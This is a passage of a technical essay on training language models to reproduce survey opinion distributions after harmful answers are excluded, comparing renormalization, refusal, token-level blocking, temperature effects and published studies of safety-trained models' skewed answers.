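GRPO made the model much more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt, but with 256 attempts it solved 11 fewer of the 200 problems than the starting model. Some hard problems have only proofs that the starting model rarely writes, and the training made those proofs even rarer. On one problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined closely, the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times out of 16. With α at 0.25, the model solved four more problems than the starting model. That difference is too small to mean much, but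 the model clearly didn't lose the rare proofs. The researchers conclude that the divergence minimized in training destroys variety, rather than the filtering out of wrong answers.

The GRPO result matters for opinions because rewarding good answers is a common way to train a model. On the immigration question, a model that says "admit fewer" every time would earn the full reward for acceptable answers. A penalty for drifting from the original model helps. Kruszewski and colleagues show that if the penalty is a KL divergence with weight β, the ideal model keeps the ratios between acceptable answers and makes each excluded answer rarer, relative to them, by a factor of e^(1/β). With β at 0.5, expulsion would fall from 12% to 1.8% and "admit fewer" would rise to 33.5%. As β approaches zero, the ideal model approaches the renormalized distribution.

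So a developer who rewards acceptable answers and penalizes drift is aiming at something close to renormalization, perhaps without having considered any other rule. The model may not reach that target, because the reward increasingly dominates the penalty as β shrinks, and training then favours popular answers.

All of this evidence comes from theorem proving, so applying it to opinions is an inference. Kruszewski and colleagues say they haven't established their results for other tasks or for larger models. The mathematics is the same, but their measure of success is easier to meet than matching a target distribution. Solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts shows that the model can still produce a rare proof, but a fringe view also has to keep its share of replies. A model that proposed open borders in 0.5% of replies, instead of the 2.3% in the renormalized target, would still have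 a 72% chance of proposing them at least once in 256 replies.

The target should also be easier to match on multiple-choice questions than on proofs. A model can represent any split of probability across six answers, so with enough training, minimizing either direction of KL divergence should give the same result. Free text, such as a proof, has far too many possible replies for the model to match the target exactly, so I expect the choice of divergence to matter much more.

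Mass-covering training lets some excluded answers survive, which is harmless in Lean but serious for opinions. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that weaker adherence to the filter would be more worrying if the aim were to make a model follow a policy. A developer can train the model to cover every acceptable view, then discard any excluded reply and sample again before the user sees it. If 2% of replies are still harmful after training, this takes only 1.02 attempts on average, and it doesn't change the ratios between the other answers. However, the developer needs a reliable way to recognize harmful replies each time the model answers.

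### Training on survey shares

Other researchers train models directly on survey results. In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2025) start with a small sample of real responses. In the first stage, the prompt describes a respondent's background and asks the question, and training adjusts the probabilities of the option labels to match the answers of people with that background.

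A group of a dozen respondents gives a very noisy distribution, so the second stage trains the model on differences between groups. It compares pairs of groups that differ in one respect, such as living in a town or in the country, and combines many such pairs to estimate how that difference shifts the answers. Training then moves the model's prediction for the smaller group in each pair towards what the estimated shift implies.

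Huang and colleagues tested the method on 20 questions from each of five surveys. For Qwen3-32B, the largest model they used, the average Wasserstein distance from the full survey was 0.942 without training, 0.119 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.103 after both stages. The small training sample was 0.135 from the full survey, so the trained model was closer to the full survey than its training data was. They estimate that the method reduces the real data needed for a given accuracy by 53% to 69%.

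They don't exclude any answers, and a developer who did would have to change the first stage, which minimizes KL(model ‖ survey). A model's option probabilities are never exactly zero, so setting expulsion to zero in the target would make the divergence infinite. The developer could use a tiny positive number instead, or reverse the direction of the divergence. Leaving expulsion out of the calculation is riskier, because if the question still lists that option, nothing in the training discourages the model from choosing it.

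Renormalization made the fringe view look three times as common in group B as in group A, although it was equally common in both. In the second stage, a model trained on differences between groups would learn this false difference and might apply it to other groups that resemble B. It would be better to train on the original shares and apply the exclusion afterwards. The model would still contain the harmful opinions, so this approach suits a research tool better than a model that anyone can download.

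### Blocking harmful words as the model writes

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) extends this kind of training to short answers in people's own words. It trains a small model, Llama-3.2 1B, on OpinionQA and on questions from the game show *Family Feud*. To one *Family Feud* question, 49 of 100 people answered magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards. The paper treats each answer as a series of tokens because the model has to produce it that way.

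Because the model writes one token at a time, a program could remove harmful answers during generation by setting the probability of any harmful continuation to zero at each step and rescaling the others. This renormalizes each step's distribution, but the result is not the same as renormalizing the distribution over whole answers.

Suppose half of all replies to an immigration question begin with "Send" and half with "Let". Of the replies that begin with "Send", 90% demand expulsion and the other 10% (5% of all replies) say "Send more staff to process applications". Every reply that begins with "Let" is acceptable.

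| Reply | Original share | Renormalization | Word-by-word blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Send", then a demand for expulsion | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| "Send more staff to process applications" | 5% | 9.1% | 50% |
| Any reply that begins with "Let" | 50% | 90.9% | 50% |

The excluded mass is 45%, so renormalization raises a view held by 5% of people to 5% / 0.55, or 9.1%. Word-by-word blocking raises it to 50%. The model still begins half its replies with "Send", because the word is harmless in itself, and once the program blocks the demand for expulsion, the 5% view is the only continuation left.

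In general, suppose an opening has probability w and a fraction H of its continuations are harmful. After renormalization, the model should use that opening with probability

w · (1 − H) / (1 − h).

Word-by-word blocking leaves the probability of an opening at w. It renormalizes within each opening before pooling, while true renormalization pools first. The two agree only if every opening has the same fraction of harmful continuations. The same mathematics applies to demographic groups with different shares of excluded answers.

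They always agree on a multiple-choice question if the model answers with a single letter, because the first token is then the whole answer and nothing harmful can follow it.

For free text, the remedy is to discard the whole failed reply and start again from the first word. Most replies that begin with "Send" then fail, so that opening's share of the surviving replies falls to the correct 9.1%. Each reply has to be held back until it is complete, which is awkward for a chatbot that shows its words as it writes them. Training on whole texts avoids this delay because the model learns to begin with "Send" less often.

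### Reading the pattern in a model's answers

To check a trained model, the developer can ask it the question many times and divide each answer's share of all replies by its share in the survey. For the immigration question, the four rules should produce these ratios:

| | Admit nobody | Admit fewer | Keep the present level | Admit more | Open the borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renormalization | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
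| Refusal rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neutral-answer rule | 1 | 1 | 1.43 | 1 | 1 |
| Nearest-view rule | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Renormalization, then sharpening | 0.37 | 1.39 | 1.30 | 0.93 | 0.09 |

If all the ratios are equal and above 1, the model has renormalized the survey. If only one is above 1, that suggests the excluded share went to a neutral or neighbouring view. If the model follows the refusal rule, every ratio is 1 and refusals make up the missing 12%.

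The last row shows what happens if popular answers gain at the expense of rare ones. Mode-seeking training can cause this, and so can a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the program draws replies using the model's own probabilities. At 0.5, it squares those probabilities and rescales them so they sum to 1. I calculated the row this way. "Open the borders" falls from 2% of replies to about 0.2%, even though the model has learned its target perfectly.

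At a temperature of 0, a model always outputs its most likely answer. That answer would be "admit fewer" under renormalization, the refusal rule and the nearest-view rule, so even the refusal rule would produce no refusals. Under the neutral-answer rule, it would be "keep the present level". Developers should therefore check the model at the temperature the finished product will use.

The number of replies needed depends on what is being checked. About 100 are enough to tell whether the model answers "admit nobody" 20% of the time, as under the nearest-view rule, or 9.1%, as under renormalization. Detecting a rise in "open the borders" from 2% to 2.3% takes about 12,000. Even if none of 1,000 replies calls for expulsion, which is an excluded answer, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million conversations.

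The cause of the pattern is also uncertain. In the Pew question on homosexuality, "not a moral issue" could gain because it is the neutral answer or because it is the view nearest the excluded one. The model may have favoured middle answers even before the exclusion. The developer can check for this by training a second copy of the model on the unaltered survey and comparing the two. Any bias they share comes from something other than the exclusion.

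### Asking for percentages instead of answers

Asking the model what percentage of a group would give each answer is faster than collecting thousands of replies, but the percentages it states may not match the answers it gives. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three models to predict the opinions of national groups in the World Values Survey. On average, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the model's most likely answer on 37% of the questions.

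The stated percentages matched human opinion more closely than the models' answer probabilities did, scoring 0.84 to 0.88 compared with 0.77 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. The answer probabilities were usually concentrated on one or two options. A model could therefore state the altered target almost perfectly and still answer "admit fewer" nearly every time.

Stated percentages can also score well by coincidence. Of the 66 countries and regions in the survey, Mongolia was the second-best match for one model's percentages, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers are spread almost evenly across the options, and models tend to state percentages that are spread the same way.

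Liu and colleagues propose averaging the two distributions, with weights that keep the model's most likely answer ranked first. Across six models and three datasets, this raised agreement with the model's most likely answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, while the total variation distance from human opinion grew from 0.288 to 0.338. The average is a more accurate description of the model, but calculating it doesn't change the replies users receive.

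An older experiment found the opposite ranking. In *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) had GPT-3.5 judge whether texts were abusive or offensive and compared the results with the votes of several human judges. For texts about Brexit, the total variation distance from the human votes was 0.36 when the model stated percentages and 0.12 or 0.13 when its answers were sampled repeatedly. The human judges agreed completely on 69% of these texts, and sampled answers reproduced this agreement better. Opinion surveys rarely produce such agreement, which may explain why Liu and colleagues got a different result.

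Neither a model's stated percentages nor its actual answers are reliably closer to human opinion, so the developer should test whichever people will use. That means the percentages for an assistant that reports public opinion and the answers for a simulated respondent.

### What safety-trained models have done

Few developers have deliberately applied any of the four rules, but many have trained models to avoid harmful replies. Comparing these models' answers with survey responses shows what this training may do to a distribution when nobody specifies where the excluded share should go.

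In 2023, Durmus and colleagues asked a model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Americans had answered "morally unacceptable", but the model assigned that answer a probability of 0.8% and assigned 67.3% to "depends on the situation".

This looks like the neutral-answer rule but doesn't quite fit it. Moving all 31% to "depends on the situation" would explain less than half of the 67.3% the model gave that answer. Unless many Americans chose that answer themselves, the model must also have taken probability away from acceptable answers. The cause is uncertain too, because Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of training with human feedback and found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled.

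In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) found a shift that was larger for some groups than for others. They gave GPT-3.5 the demographic profiles of simulated Americans and asked it questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, including one about same-sex marriage and one about whether growing racial and ethnic diversity makes the country a better place to live.

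| Group and answer | Real respondents | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Black, approve of same-sex marriage | 57.08% | 95.67% |
| White, approve of same-sex marriage | 70.43% | 77.46% |
| Black, diversity makes the country better | 55% | 98% |
| White, diversity makes the country better | 54% | 87% |

Among real respondents, white people were more likely than Black people to approve of same-sex marriage, but the simulation reversed the order. Answers other than approval were about 90% rarer in the simulation than in the real data for Black respondents, but only 24% rarer for white respondents. None of the four rules would do this if the developer excluded the same answer for everyone.

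Sun and colleagues suspect that training GPT-3.5 to be harmless caused the shift. That is plausible, since the shift was largest on sensitive subjects, but they didn't compare the model with a version that lacked this training.

Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because they used models that developers have long since replaced. In December 2025, Chapala and colleagues repeated the design of Sun and colleagues with three newer models and found that these also leaned towards socially acceptable answers. None of the three was among the strongest models available even then.

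A developer who checks only a model's average lean across questions could easily miss errors on individual questions. Llama-3.1-70B had the smallest average lean of these models, at 0.117, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Ignoring direction, its average error was 0.178. It leaned strongly towards the acceptable answer on racial diversity but chose approval of same-sex marriage less often than real people did.

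Chapala and colleagues also tried to reduce the lean by changing the prompt. Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of what "you" think, reliably reduced it in two of the three models. Promising that nobody would judge the answers, as interviewers often do with real people, made GPT-4.1-mini's answers less accurate. These results suggest that part of the missing opinion is still in the model and that whether it appears depends partly on how the question is worded. A developer who wants the opinion gone therefore has reason to test several wordings.

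More recent work suggests that safety training doesn't cause every distortion. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compares models with versions that have had their safety training removed. The effect on accuracy varied a lot between models and was close to zero in one. Language models also gave too narrow a range of answers, but so did conventional statistical models trained to predict the same responses. Predicting a person's opinion from a few facts about them pulls the predictions towards the average, with or without safety training.

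*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more firmly that safety training shifts the values current models express. It adds that a researcher who looks only at the model's answers cannot detect the shift. The two papers are compatible if the shift differs between models, but either way the developer needs a human survey for comparison.

None of these experiments shows which of the four rules works best, and I know of none that trains the same model under all four. Kruszewski and colleagues come closest, but they train every version to give correct proofs and never test a refusal or a substitute answer. A direct comparison would need one starting model, one survey and five training sets, one for each rule and one unaltered. It should also include questions where the developer removed no opinions, because training a model to avoid an opinion on immigration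 might change its answers on housing or schools.
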